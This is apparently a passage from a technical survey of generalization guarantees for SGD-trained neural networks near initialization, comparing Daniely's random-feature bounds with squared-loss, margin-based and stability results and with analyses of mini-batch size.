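In words, whenever the current weights do worse than v* on a batch by more than ηL²C²/2, the step brings them closer to v*. They start at distance ‖v*‖, because v₁ = 0, so this can't go on for long. Summing over T steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last, and the last only helps. Dividing by T leaves

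average of Fₜ(vₜ) − Fₜ(v*) ≤ ‖v*‖²/(2ηT) + ηL²C²/2.

Each batch is fresh, so the expected value of Fₜ(vₜ) is the expected population risk at step t. The algorithm returns the weights from a random step, so their expected population risk is the average of these values over all steps.

A small η makes the first term large, because the weights can't travel as far as v* in T steps. A large η makes the second term large, because each step overshoots. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η = M/(LC√T), where it is LCM/√T. In the worked example, with M = 10 and T = 40,000, the best η is 0.05 and the sum is 0.05. A step size ten times larger or smaller raises the sum to about 0.25.

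Adding the risk of the stand-in f_q gives the full bound, L(f⋆) + LRCM/√(qd) + LCM/√T. This bound contains no logarithm, so this part of the proof doesn't need the logarithmic factors that the Õ in the theorem's width allows. The theorem covers all batch sizes because the batch size b matters only through the length of Gₜ, which is at most LC for every b.

### The reviewers' objection to the first step

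The paper fully proves the random-feature bound and the SGD bound, but not the reduction to a linear model. The 2019 version says only that the equivalence is "not hard to show". One NeurIPS reviewer of Daniely's paper complained that the submission only sketched the proof of this lemma, numbered 12 in the supplement. The reviewer found the sketch so vague about activations with kinks that the ReLU results were "particularly questionable". After the author's response, the reviewer raised the score but still asked for full proofs. The meta-review was favourable overall, but it repeated the request and noted that the rebuttal had not sufficiently addressed the point.

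The proceedings version of Daniely's paper does not resolve the objection. Its main text defers all proofs to the appendix. The supplement posted with it is still the anonymous submission, which carries the title of his other 2020 paper on memorising Gaussian points and only sketches the proof of Lemma 12.

The sketch covers smooth activations reasonably well. It shows that the weights stay in a ball whose radius shrinks as 1/B, then drops the quadratic part of the expansion. That part is missing a factor of B, but it is still of order 1/B with the factor restored, so the conclusion stands. For the ReLU, one short paragraph argues that the input to each neuron barely moves, so no training example crosses a kink. The sketch does not estimate how likely a crossing is.

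General results on lazy training do not fill the gap. Boix-Adserà and Littwin require a twice-differentiable model, which excludes the ReLU, and treat only the squared loss, which Daniely's theorem excludes. They note that for general losses the 2018 bounds need either a well-conditioned problem or an α exponential in the training time, and they list a polynomial α as an open question. Lemma 7 is stated with a polynomial B for convex Lipschitz losses, but it compares only expected risks, not the trained functions.

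The missing estimate for the ReLU is short, however. If a neuron's initial weight vector w is standard Gaussian and x has length 1, then ⟨w, x⟩ is a standard normal variable, and the probability that it lies within δ of zero is at most 0.8δ. A neuron whose weights have moved by at most δ can switch on or off only for inputs where ⟨w, x⟩ lies in that range. In the worked example, the step size in the network's own units is 0.05/(2qB²), so over 40,000 steps a neuron moves by at most about 2.5/B. With B = 1,000, on average at most about 0.2% of the neurons have switched on or off for a fresh example.

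Kinks in the loss cause a different problem. The hinge loss has slope −1 just below its kink and 0 just above it, so two runs with nearly equal outputs can take quite different steps and drift apart. Comparing the paths of the network and the linear model can then fail even for large B. The theorem does not need that comparison, because the distance argument also works on the network directly. That argument only requires ⟨Gₜ, vₜ − v*⟩ to be at least the difference in loss, up to a small error, which holds for any convex Lipschitz loss if the network is nearly linear in its weights. The result is therefore very likely correct with a polynomial B, but the paper doesn't contain this argument.

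### What the proof gives up

The drawback of this simplicity is that the hidden weights hardly move. In the worked example, each hidden weight vector starts with a length of about 10 and moves by at most 2.5/B. The theorem is therefore in effect a guarantee for a kernel method. Whether trained networks behave like this is an empirical question.

The proof also relies on the unusual initialisation. Under standard Xavier initialisation, the case that Daniely left open, the output weights are independent Gaussians of variance 1/q, so each is about 0.05 in size when q = 400. The network's initial output is then typically about 1 in size, as large as the labels. To represent a function of kernel norm 10, the 800 hidden weight vectors would each have to move by about 0.25. That could shift ⟨w, x⟩ by up to a quarter of its typical size, which is enough to switch some neurons on or off, so the linear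 approximation could not be relied on at this width.

The width bound shows one reason why the theorem is hard to extend to deeper networks. Its factor of d arises because the gradient for a hidden weight vector is a scalar multiple of x, and x is evenly spread. In a deeper network, the gradient for a weight vector in a later layer is a scalar multiple of the previous layer's output. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they share a common direction. In a wide random layer, about a third (1/π) of their squared length lies along the all-ones vector. Their R is then more than half its worst possible value, and most of the saving disappears.

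Finally, the theorem bounds only the expected error, so any bound for a single run has to come from Markov's inequality. For example, if the expected error is at most 18%, the chance that a particular run has an error of 36% or more is at most one half.

### The 2017 proof, which relies on the last layer

Daniely's 2017 paper had already covered deep networks with standard hidden weights, but it required far greater width. Daniely sets the output weights to zero, the opposite extreme from a large B, and draws the hidden weights from Xavier initialisation, which scales Gaussian weights so that every neuron's output has mean square 1. Because the output weights are zero, the hidden weights have zero gradient at the first step, so the output layer does the learning. The comparison class therefore uses a different kernel, the conjugate kernel, whose features are the outputs of the last hidden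 layer.

The proof compares SGD on the whole network with SGD on the output layer alone. With high probability over the initial weights, there are output weights W*, of length at most M/√r for r neurons per layer, that do nearly as well as the best function in the class. Training only the output layer is a convex problem, so the distance argument above applies. The hidden layers train too, but with a step size proportional to 1/r they change so slowly that W* remains almost as good throughout. The loss at each step is still convex in the output weights, so the distance argument also holds for the whole network, with W* as the fixed target.

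For ReLU networks and a convex 1-Lipschitz loss, the conditions are, up to universal constants:

- a step size of η′/r, with η′ at most ε/K²;
- at least M²/(η′ε) steps;
- a width r of at least (Tη′)²M²K⁴/ε², times a logarithm, plus the dimension d of each input vector.

K depends on the architecture and grows exponentially with depth, by a factor of √32 per layer before a further factor for how the layers connect. For fully connected networks, K is polynomial in the input size up to logarithmic depth, which is why the theorem limits depth. The batch size is arbitrary, for the same reason as in the 2019 theorem. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, some step of the run has an expected risk within ε of the best in the class, and δ appears only inside the logarithm.

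Substituting the smallest allowed values gives T of order K²M²/ε² and r of order K⁴M⁶/ε⁴. The number of steps depends on M and ε as in the 2019 theorem, but the width grows much faster. For one hidden layer K is 8, so M = 10 and ε = 0.1 give about 4 × 10¹³ neurons before constants and logarithms, compared with 800 in the worked example. The two kernels differ, so a norm of 10 does not describe the same functions in both cases, but this does not explain a gap this large.

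The 2017 paper also has a theorem for random output weights, but its guarantee is weaker. The distance argument begins at distance ‖v*‖ because the weights start at zero. It doesn't work for random output weights because their norm is too large, so Daniely uses a different argument, which covers only the logistic loss on data that the kernel separates with a margin. It takes on the order of M⁴/ε⁴ steps and guarantees success only with probability at least 1/4.

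In the same paper Daniely measured his result by capacity, the number of examples an algorithm needs to reach 10% error with 90% probability. For a two-layer ReLU network with n hidden neurons, the class of functions his theorem covers has capacity of order n^(1/3), which matches a width proportional to M⁶. The class of all functions the network can compute has capacity of order n². He challenged readers to prove that SGD learns some class whose capacity grows faster than n. The 2019 theorem proves this, because with d inputs, a fixed ε and order d neurons, it covers every labelling of about d² random points on the sphere, a class with capacity of order d².

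## How do width and sample requirements change under other assumptions?

At batch size 1, Daniely's theorem uses about M²/ε² examples and a network with about M²R²/ε² parameters. No method can learn the same class of functions with many fewer examples, so a guarantee with a faster rate has to assume more about the data. Theorems of this kind use other losses and assumptions, and require widths that range from a power of log n to an exponential in n.

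### Lower bounds for the kernel class

Daniely states that his number of examples is optimal up to a constant factor for every non-linear activation, even if the inputs must be evenly spread. He gives no proof, but the standard argument uses a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and M² equally likely inputs whose feature vectors are perpendicular. Each input xᵢ has a hidden sign sᵢ, and its label is a slightly biased coin flip that equals sᵢ with probability (1 + δ)/2 and −sᵢ otherwise. The function Σᵢ sᵢk(xᵢ, x) equals sᵢ at xᵢ and has kernel norm M, so it lies in the comparison class whatever the signs are.

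Under the hinge loss, a prediction h(xᵢ) between −1 and 1 has expected loss 1 − δsᵢh(xᵢ), so the comparison function has risk 1 − δ. With δ = 2ε, a predictor within ε of that risk must have an average sᵢh(xᵢ) of at least 1/2, so it must guess the favoured side of at least three coins in four. That takes on the order of 1/δ² tosses per coin, or M²/ε² examples in total. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, there are 100 coins, each favouring its side 60 to 40. Eleven tosses identify the favoured side about 75% of the time, so any algorithm needs roughly 1,100 examples. The guarantee for SGD on the kernel features uses 10,000.

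Linear activations are an exception. Their kernel is linear, so d-dimensional inputs have at most d perpendicular feature vectors, and the argument works only up to M² = d. With a non-linear activation, a function of norm about √n can fit any signs on n random points even when n is far larger than d, as in the memorisation theorem.

A related argument gives a lower bound on the number of parameters. A class that contains every sign pattern on n ≈ M² points contains 2^n patterns. A two-layer ReLU network with p weights can produce only about n^(cp) of them, for some constant c, so p must be at least M², up to a logarithmic factor, to produce them all.

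This lower bound does not grow as ε shrinks, since fitting all the signs exactly also takes about M² parameters. So Daniely claims that his network size is optimal only up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. In the earlier example with M = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 100 parameters, while the theorem uses 80,000 hidden weights.

The factor 1/ε² may be avoidable. Daniely's refined theorem removes it for memorising random labels, and the factor also depends on the loss. With a Lipschitz loss, the root-mean-square error of the random features, CRM/√(qd), adds directly to the risk. With the squared loss ½(y − h(x))² and a best predictor inside the kernel class, the excess risk is half the mean squared error. The same variance calculation then bounds the approximation part by C²R²M²/(2qd), so about M²R²/ε parameters are enough for that part.

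### Squared loss and a smooth target

For the squared loss, the best possible predictor is the conditional mean f⋆(x) = E[y | x], and the excess risk measures a predictor's distance from it. Theorems for this loss usually make two assumptions, both stated in terms of the kernel's eigenvalues.

The kernel defines a linear operator f ↦ E[k(·, x)f(x)] with eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. Gradient descent on the population risk of the kernel model learns the target's component along each eigenfunction separately. After T steps of size η, a fraction (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵀ of the i-th component remains unlearned. Gradient descent has therefore learned most of the components with eigenvalues well above 1/(ηT) and little of those with eigenvalues well below it.

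The source condition describes how smooth the target f⋆ = Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ is. With exponent β, it requires Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ^(2β) to be finite, so a larger β means a smoother target. At β = 1/2 this sum is the squared kernel norm, so the target belongs to Daniely's comparison class for some M. A β below 1/2 allows targets with infinite kernel norm.

The capacity condition describes how fast the eigenvalues fall. It requires Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ), which is roughly the number of eigenvalues above λ, to grow no faster than λ^(−γ) as λ shrinks. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and every bounded kernel satisfies the condition with γ = 1.

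The two exponents determine the rate. Let λ = 1/(ηT). The unlearned components contribute a squared error of order λ^(2β). Training has fitted about λ^(−γ) coefficients, each with a squared error of about 1/n, which adds λ^(−γ)/n. The two errors are equal when λ = n^(−1/(2β+γ)), and the excess risk is then of order

n^(−2β/(2β+γ)).

No method has a better worst-case rate under these conditions. With β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the rate is n^(−1/2), the same as for a kernel ball. With β = 1 and γ = 1/2, it is n^(−0.8), so reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes about 300 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

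Atsushi Nitanda and Taiji Suzuki proved this rate in 2021 for two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained by one-pass SGD with β between 1/2 and 1. Their algorithm returns the average of all the iterates. According to Zhou and colleagues, the theorem requires a width exponential in the number of examples n, and e^n has 435 digits when n is 1,000.

Cao, Guo and Shi (2024), in *Generalization Analysis of Online Stochastic Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the required width to a polynomial in the number of steps T. They also analyse the weights after the last step, which practitioners normally keep. Each step uses one fresh example and pulls the weights slightly back towards their initial values. The step size and the strength of the pull both decay on a schedule that does not depend on T, so the algorithm can run on a stream of unknown length.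 For 1/2 < β ≤ 1, the excess risk is of order T^(−2β/(2β+1)), which is the best rate without a capacity assumption. The width must be at least T^(3+1/(2β+1)).

At β = 1, a thousand examples and a width of order 10¹⁰ give an error of order 0.01. A width of order 10⁸ would be enough for the part of the proof by Cao and colleagues that bounds how far the network departs from SGD on its own finite-width kernel. The rest of the requirement comes from comparing that kernel with its infinite-width limit. Most of the neurons in this proof are therefore needed to make the random kernel accurate, which is the only reason Daniely's theorem needs width.

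Zhou and colleagues extend the optimal rate to deep fully connected networks with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. They show that the trained network stays close to the predictor that full-batch gradient descent would reach with the infinite-width kernel. Their bounds on the mean squared distance between the two, leaving out logarithms and a constant that grows exponentially with depth, are

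d(ηT)⁴/m for full-batch gradient descent, and

d(ηT)⁵/m + η for SGD with one example per step.

When β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the target excess risk is n^(−1/2) and training must reach ηT = √n. Full-batch gradient descent can use a constant step size, so it takes about √n steps of n gradients each, for a total of n^1.5 gradient evaluations. The distance bound, dn²/m, falls below n^(−1/2) once the width m reaches about d·n^2.5.

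SGD has the extra term η, which comes from gradient noise, so its step size can be at most about n^(−1/2). It then needs n steps to reach ηT = √n, with one gradient evaluation per step. The distance bound is dn^2.5/m + n^(−1/2), so the width must be about d·n³. For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, full-batch descent takes 100 steps and a million gradient evaluations at a width of order 10¹². SGD takes 10,000 evaluations at a width of order 10¹⁴. If these widths are taken literally, SGD needs more computation overall, because one gradient of a deep network takes on the order of m² operations. SGD needs less computation only when both methods train a network of the same width.

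This version of SGD draws with replacement, so about 37% of the training set is still unused after n draws, but this does not affect the rate.

At initialisation, Zhou and colleagues pair the neurons of the last hidden layer. These pairs also cancel the gradients to every earlier layer, so only the last hidden layer contributes to the kernel at the start. In the lazy regime, the earlier layers act as a fixed random transformation of the input. The theorem therefore covers deep networks, but it doesn't show any benefit from training their lower layers.

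For two-layer networks trained by full-batch descent, Zhou and colleagues list an earlier result by Nguyen and Mücke with a width of d⁵√n in the same case. That width is also 10¹² for 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, but it grows far more slowly with n. The two-layer proof relies on the neurons being independent random features. In a deep network, the features of different layers depend on each other, so Zhou and colleagues instead compare directly with the infinite-width kernel.

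Their experiment suggests that the required widths are much larger than necessary. They trained networks with 64 to 512 neurons per layer by full-batch gradient descent on a quadratic target in five dimensions. Wider networks followed the infinite-width kernel more closely, and their test error approached that of the kernel method. However, the experiment covers only one easy target in low dimension.

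A stronger assumption on the target gives a rate of 1/n even with noisy labels. Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, assume that the target is a polynomial of fixed degree k and the inputs are uniform on the sphere. Such polynomials form a space of dimension about dᵏ, for which the best possible squared error is of order dᵏ/n.

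Yang and Li reach this rate with full-batch gradient descent that projects each update onto the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. They also add features that let a ReLU network learn the odd powers it would otherwise miss. For a quadratic in 10 dimensions and an error of 0.01, their guarantee requires on the order of 10,000 examples, compared with a million in a 2022 result by Nichani and colleagues. The guarantee holds only for errors below about d^(−k), and standard training does not include the projection.

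### Data separable with a margin

The coins in the lower bound are hard to learn because their labels are noisy. If the labels are noise-free and the initial features separate the classes, far fewer examples are enough.

Formally, the data have margin τ if there is a direction V of length 1 in weight space with

yᵢ⟨∇h(xᵢ; W⁰), V⟩ ≥ τ for every training example.

If a linear model whose weights V have norm 1 separates the data with margin τ, then the model with weights V/τ has zero hinge loss and norm 1/τ. Daniely's theorem with M = 1/τ would need about 1/(τ²ε²) examples, while the best margin-based theorems need about 1/(τ²ε), up to logarithms. For labels that depend on the sign of x₁x₂ on the corners of the cube, the margin is of order 1/d, so the requirement falls from d²/ε² examples to d²/ε.

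Ji and Telgarsky showed in 2020 that polylogarithmic width, meaning a power of log n, is enough in this setting. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) states Ji and Telgarsky's result for two-layer ReLU networks as a test error of order 1/(τ²√n) at a width of polylog(n)/τ⁸. The rate is still 1/√n because the proof bounds the gap between training and test error uniformly over a class of networks.

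Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, improved the rate to 1/n for smooth activations, using full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss ℓ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y·h(x; W). The Hessian of this loss with respect to the weights is

ℓ″(u) ∇h∇hᵀ + ℓ′(u) y ∇²h.

The ℓ″ term is never negative, so all negative curvature comes from the ℓ′ term. With an output scaled by 1/√m, the size of ∇²h is at most C₂/√m, where C₂ is the largest value of |σ″|. The logistic loss satisfies |ℓ′| ≤ ℓ, so the negative curvature is at most C₂/√m times the current loss and shrinks as the loss falls. Squared loss has no such bound, because its slope shrinks only as the square root of the loss.

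The weights also move only a short distance. Reducing the logistic loss to 1/T requires the linear model to have outputs of about log T, and therefore weights of length about log(T)/τ. Taheri and Thrampoulidis require a width proportional to the fourth power of this distance. Up to logarithmic factors, the training loss after T steps is at most of order 1/(τ²T) and the gap between training and test loss is of order 1/(τ²n), so T ≈ n steps give a test loss of order 1/(τ²n).

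The constants are large even in the paper's simplest example, a tanh network that starts at zero and is trained on linearly separable data. The width condition is m ≥ 64²C₂²(2 ln T/τ)⁴, with C₂ about 0.77. For T = n = 10,000, this gives about 280 million neurons at the largest possible margin, τ = 1, and nearly 3 trillion at τ = 0.1.

All the neurons in this example start at the same point, and those with the same output sign receive identical gradients. Since tanh is odd, the neurons with the opposite output sign mirror them. The network therefore computes a multiple of one tanh neuron throughout training and ends up as a linear classifier, so the width condition is far from necessary in this example.

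Taheri and colleagues extend the 1/n rate to deep networks. Their bound on the test loss is of order 1/(τ²n), times a factor exponential in depth. It does not depend on the width m, whereas an earlier bound for deep ReLU networks grew with √(m/n). The required width is still polylogarithmic in n, but the power of the logarithm is 6D + 4 for D hidden layers. With three hidden layers and 10,000 examples, (ln n)²² is more than 10²¹.

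With noisy labels, the advantage disappears. Taheri and colleagues prove an excess risk of order 1/√n after √n steps, and the width must grow polynomially.

Margin arguments also work for other architectures, such as Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), in which each connection applies its own learnable function of one variable and each neuron adds the results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* that a two-layer KAN of polylogarithmic width, trained by full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, reaches a population risk of order 1/(τ⁴n) up to logarithmic factors. They leave SGD to future work.

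Wang and colleagues also measured τ, which few papers on margins do. They generated data whose labels depend on the signs of two coordinates, with a gap around the boundary, and computed the largest margin that randomly initialised networks achieve. At 512 hidden neurons the KAN had a margin of about 0.060, and a ReLU network with the same number of parameters had 0.028. The assumption therefore held on this dataset, but at the KAN's margin the factor 1/τ⁴ is about 78,000, so the risk bound exceeds 1 until n passes that number, even ignoring the logarithms. In their experiments on synthetic data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy stopped improving at around 24 hidden neurons.

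### Stability and the path of the weights

Algorithmic stability gives bounds for noisy data and the squared loss without comparing the network to a kernel method. The proofs track two training runs on datasets that differ in one example.

For a smooth convex loss and a small enough step size, a gradient step can widen the gap between the two runs only through the one example that differs. A network's loss also has negative curvature, which can widen the gap further. For a two-layer network with a smooth activation, the squared loss and output weights of ±1/√m, the negative curvature is at most of order ρ/√m, where ρ is the distance the weights have moved. Each step then stretches the gap by a factor of at most about 1 + ηρ/√m. Over T steps, this stretching multiplies the gap by at most a constant if ηTρ is at most √m. Since ρ is at most of order √(ηT), a width of order (ηT)³ is enough.

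Dominic Richards and Ilja Kuzborskij used this approach for full-batch gradient descent in 2021, but their full theorem required a width of (ηT)⁵. The larger power came from their bound on the optimisation error, which had a term of order (ηT)^1.5/√m. The width m has to reach (ηT)⁵ for that term to be no larger than the usual optimisation error of 1/(ηT).

*Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei, Jin and Ying, 2022) reduced the whole width requirement to (ηT)³ and extended the result to SGD with single-example batches. The older proof allowed the weights to end up √(ηT) away from a good reference solution, but Lei, Jin and Ying show that in many cases they stay within a constant distance of it. The weights can only end up far away if their training loss is well below that of the reference. Stability prevents this by keeping the training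 loss close to the population risk, which can't be far below that of a near-optimal reference. The constant distance shrinks the extra term to √(ηT)/√m, which is below 1/(ηT) once m is about (ηT)³.

These theorems compare the trained network with the best network of the same width. If the best network's weights have bounded norm, both algorithms reach an excess risk of order n^(−1/2) with ηT = √n. The required width is then n^1.5, compared with n^2.5 before. For 10,000 examples, that is a million neurons instead of ten billion, ignoring constants. Full-batch descent needs n^1.5 gradient evaluations and SGD needs n, as in Zhou and colleagues' theorem. If the best network has zero risk, the rate improves to 1/n with ηT = n, but the required width rises to n³. The SGD guarantee covers the average risk over all steps, because SGD's training loss may not fall at every step.

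The proof by Lei and colleagues assumes that no iterate has a lower expected risk than the reference solution, which nobody can check in practice. They point out that if the assumption fails, some iterate is already very good. *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) removes the assumption for full-batch gradient descent and also covers three-layer networks.

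Wang and colleagues also vary the output scale, dividing the output by mᶜ with c between 1/2 and 1. The width condition becomes (ηT)^(3/(2c)), and they conclude that a larger c requires less over-parameterisation. This comparison holds ηT and the size of the best weights fixed. For a fixed target function, a larger c requires more width, because it shrinks the output and the weights must be larger by a factor of about m^(c−1/2) to compensate. Their conditions then require ηT to be about n^(c/(3−4c)), which makes the width n^(3/(6−8c)). This is n^1.5 at c = 0.5 and n^2.5 at c = 0.6, and no width satisfies the conditions once c reaches 0.75.

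### Why Daniely's network can be so much narrower

The table gives the resources each theorem requires to reach an excess risk of ε. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on depth. A batch size of n means every step uses the whole training set.

| Theorem | Assumption | Loss | Batch | Examples | Steps | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely | benchmark of norm M, R-bounded inputs | convex, Lipschitz | any b | bM²/ε² | M²/ε² | M²R²/(dε²) |
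| Cao and colleagues | source condition, β = 1 | squared | 1 | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε⁵ |
| Zhou and colleagues, SGD | β = 1/2, γ = 1 | squared | 1 | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | d/ε⁶ |
| Zhou and colleagues, full batch | β = 1/2, γ = 1 | squared | n | 1/ε² | 1/ε | d/ε⁵ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | margin τ | logistic | n | 1/(τ²ε) | 1/(τ²ε) | powers of log n and 1/τ |
| Wang and colleagues, KAN | margin τ | logistic | n | 1/(τ⁴ε) | 1/(τ⁴ε) | powers of log n, times 1/τ⁶ |
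| Lei and colleagues, SGD | best network has bounded weights | squared | 1 | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Lei and colleagues, full batch | best network has bounded weights | squared | n | 1/ε² | 1/ε | 1/ε³ |

For 10,000 evenly spread examples in 100 dimensions, Daniely's two error terms are equal when the network has q = n/d = 100 pairs of neurons, or 200 neurons in total. For the same number of examples, Zhou and colleagues' theorem for SGD needs a width of order 10¹⁴. Both results give an error of order 1/√n, although for different losses.

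Part of the difference comes from the output scale. Daniely's B can be very large. The other theorems tie the output scale to the width, usually as 1/√m, so only extra neurons can keep the training lazy or the loss nearly convex.

A free output scale alone would not close the gap, however. Zhou and colleagues' bound for full-batch descent has three parts. The distance between the network and its linear approximation is of order (ηT)³/m, the distance between that approximation and its own kernel method is of order (ηT)⁴/m, and the distance between the finite-width and infinite-width kernel methods is of order d(ηT)⁴/m. A very large output scale would make the first two negligible but leave the third, which is the largest, so the required width would still be about d·n^2.5.

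Daniely's proof needs only one function in the span of the random features that is accurate on average over the inputs, so it doesn't compare the two kernels. The factor of d in his favour comes from this weaker requirement. Zhou and colleagues track the trained predictor itself and bound the difference between the two kernels at every pair of inputs on the sphere. This difference is of order √(d/m), so the width they require increases with d, whereas Daniely's decreases. Training can amplify the difference by a factor of (ηT)², which is n in the worked case.

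The slope of the squared loss grows with the error, so a proof has to control the network's output throughout training, which is unnecessary with a Lipschitz loss. Zhou and colleagues also compare the network with the best predictor of any kind, not only with functions of norm at most M. Their theorems require 2β + γ > 1. With γ = 1, which every bounded kernel allows, they cover every β > 0, including targets with infinite kernel norm. When β > 1/2, the optimal rate is faster, and the network must follow the kernel method more closely to match it.

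In exchange, Daniely's guarantee doesn't improve on easier data. For noise-free data with margin τ = 0.1 and a million examples, his step term M/√n is 0.01, while the margin-based bound 1/(τ²n) is 0.0001, ignoring logarithmic factors.

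## What does a larger batch buy while the network stays close to its starting weights?

As the worked example showed, a larger batch does not reduce the number of steps in Daniely's guarantee. Large batches are useful mainly because many processors can compute their gradients in parallel, so a guarantee that leaves the number of steps unchanged gives no reason to use them. Other theorems do give a reason, under further assumptions.

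### Why the batch size is missing from Daniely's theorem

Besides convexity, Daniely's proof needs only that the average gradient Gₜ of a batch is unbiased and has length at most LC, and both conditions hold for any batch size. The gradient's length enters the distance argument through the term η²‖Gₜ‖², which measures how far a step can overshoot.

Averaging does shrink part of this term. Let F be the population risk of the linear model and g the gradient on one example. For b independent examples,

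E‖Gₜ‖² = ‖∇F‖² + (E‖g‖² − ‖∇F‖²)/b.

The part divided by b is noise. The remaining part, ‖∇F‖², is the squared length of the population gradient and does not depend on b. If the loss has kinks, this gradient can stay large right up to the minimum. For example, the slope of F(w) = |w| is +1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so even with exact gradients, steps of size η end up jumping back and forth across zero. A smaller η makes the jumps smaller, but training then takes more steps. Daniely's theorem covers every convex Lipschitz loss, so his proof has to allow for this case.

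His condition on the inputs supports a better bound, although he doesn't use it for this purpose. At unit scale, the feature vector Ψ(x) consists of q blocks aᵢ(x)x/√q, where aᵢ(x) is the slope of the activation at neuron i. For any unit vector v in weight space, with a block vᵢ for each neuron, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

⟨v, Ψ(x)⟩² = (1/q)(Σᵢ aᵢ(x)⟨vᵢ, x⟩)² ≤ C² Σᵢ ⟨vᵢ, x⟩².

On an R-bounded distribution the right side averages at most C²R²/d. The population gradient is the average of Ψ(x) times the slope of the loss, so its length is at most LCR/√d, and

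E‖Gₜ‖² ≤ L²C²(1/b + R²/d).

The step term of the theorem then becomes LCM·√((1/b + R²/d)/T), and batches of up to about d/R² examples reduce the number of steps almost in proportion. In the worked example, d/R² is 100. If the step size rises from 0.05 to about 2.8, a batch of 128 needs about 710 steps and 91,000 examples, compared with 40,000 steps and 5.12 million examples in the original bound. No batch size reduces the number of steps below 400. In the worst case, R = √d, the gain disappears.

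### Smooth losses

A loss without kinks removes the obstacle, because its gradient has to shrink near a minimum. The bound for this case has three constants. (From here on, β and σ no longer stand for the source exponent and the activation.)

- β is the smoothness of the risk: moving the weights by some distance changes ∇F by at most β times that distance.
- D is the distance from the starting weights to the target v*. In Daniely's linear model it equals M.
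- σ is the gradient noise: σ² is the variance of the gradient on one example.

The batch gradient is ∇F(vₜ) plus noise with mean zero and variance at most σ²/b. If η is at most 1/β, smoothness implies that the risk after one step satisfies

E F(vₜ₊₁) ≤ F(vₜ) − (η/2)‖∇F(vₜ)‖² + ησ²/(2b).

So a long population gradient is no longer a pure cost, because the risk falls by an amount that compensates for the overshoot. Inserting this inequality into the distance argument cancels ‖∇F‖² and leaves

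E‖vₜ₊₁ − v*‖² ≤ ‖vₜ − v*‖² − 2η(E F(vₜ₊₁) − F(v*)) + 2η²σ²/b.

Summing over T steps bounds the average excess risk by D²/(2ηT) + ησ²/b. The best η is D√b/(σ√(2T)), or 1/β if that is smaller. Up to constant factors, the result is

excess risk ≤ βD²/T + σD/√(bT).

Dekel, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2010) proved a bound of this form in *Optimal Distributed Online Prediction Using Mini-Batches*. With n fresh examples, T = n/b and the bound is βD²b/n + σD/√n. The batch size appears only in the first term, which stays below the second until b reaches about σ√n/(βD). Up to that size, increasing the batch size at most doubles the bound.

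The table shows the case of a million examples with β, D and σ all equal to 1.

| Batch size b | Steps T | βD²/T | σD/√n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0110 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1010 |

Training for 1,000 steps with a batch of 1,000 achieves the same as training for a million steps on single examples. Increasing the batch to 10,000 cuts the number of steps to 100 but makes the bound more than five times worse.

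At fixed n, the best step size η grows in proportion to the batch size b, about b/1,000 in this example, until it reaches the limit 1/β at the threshold. Beyond that point the steps can't get any longer, so reducing the gradient noise further doesn't help. Under the same bound, the number of steps needed to reach excess risk ε falls in proportion to 1/b until b is about σ²/(βε), then levels off near βD²/ε. That value of b is the theoretical version of the critical batch size, which researchers have also measured on real networks.

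Dekel and colleagues studied how to spread a stream of data over k machines. If the machines never communicate, their total loss in excess of the best predictor is √k times that of a single machine k times as fast. If they average their gradients over batches that grow slowly with the length of the stream, the leading term of this excess loss matches the single machine's. In their prediction setting, however, the system discards the gradients of examples that arrive while the machines communicate. For a stream of 15,000 examples, with 100 arriving during each exchange, their formula gives a batch of about 25, so the system would discard the gradients of four examples in five.

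The smooth bound also applies to the lazy network. The logistic loss has second derivative at most 1/4, so by the calculation above β is at most C²R²/(4d) for Daniely's linear model. For M = 100 and d = 100, his theorem needs 4 million steps to reach ε = 0.1. With evenly spread inputs and the ReLU, β is at most 0.0025 and σ is at most 1. Up to constant factors, training on 4 million examples then takes only 500 steps with batches of about 8,000. If R = 10, the worst case in 100 dimensions, β can be 0.25, the batch-size threshold drops to 80, and training takes 50,000 steps. R therefore affects how far a large batch can reduce the number of steps, although the step count in Daniely's theorem does not depend on R.

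### When the best loss is near zero, and what acceleration adds

The threshold σ√n/(βD) shrinks with the noise σ, which can be tiny if the target fits the data almost perfectly. For a non-negative smooth loss, the squared length of the gradient is at most 4β times the loss, so a target with zero loss has zero gradient on every example. Cotter, Shamir and colleagues (2011), in *Better Mini-Batch Algorithms via Accelerated Gradient Methods*, used this fact to bound the excess risk in terms of the best risk F(v*). With β and D held constant, the excess risk of SGD is of order √(F(v*)/n) + b/n, and the threshold is √(F(v*)n). For a million examples, the threshold is 1,000 if the best risk is 1, and 100 if it is 0.01. If the best risk is zero, plain SGD needs about 1/ε steps to reach excess risk ε at any batch size.

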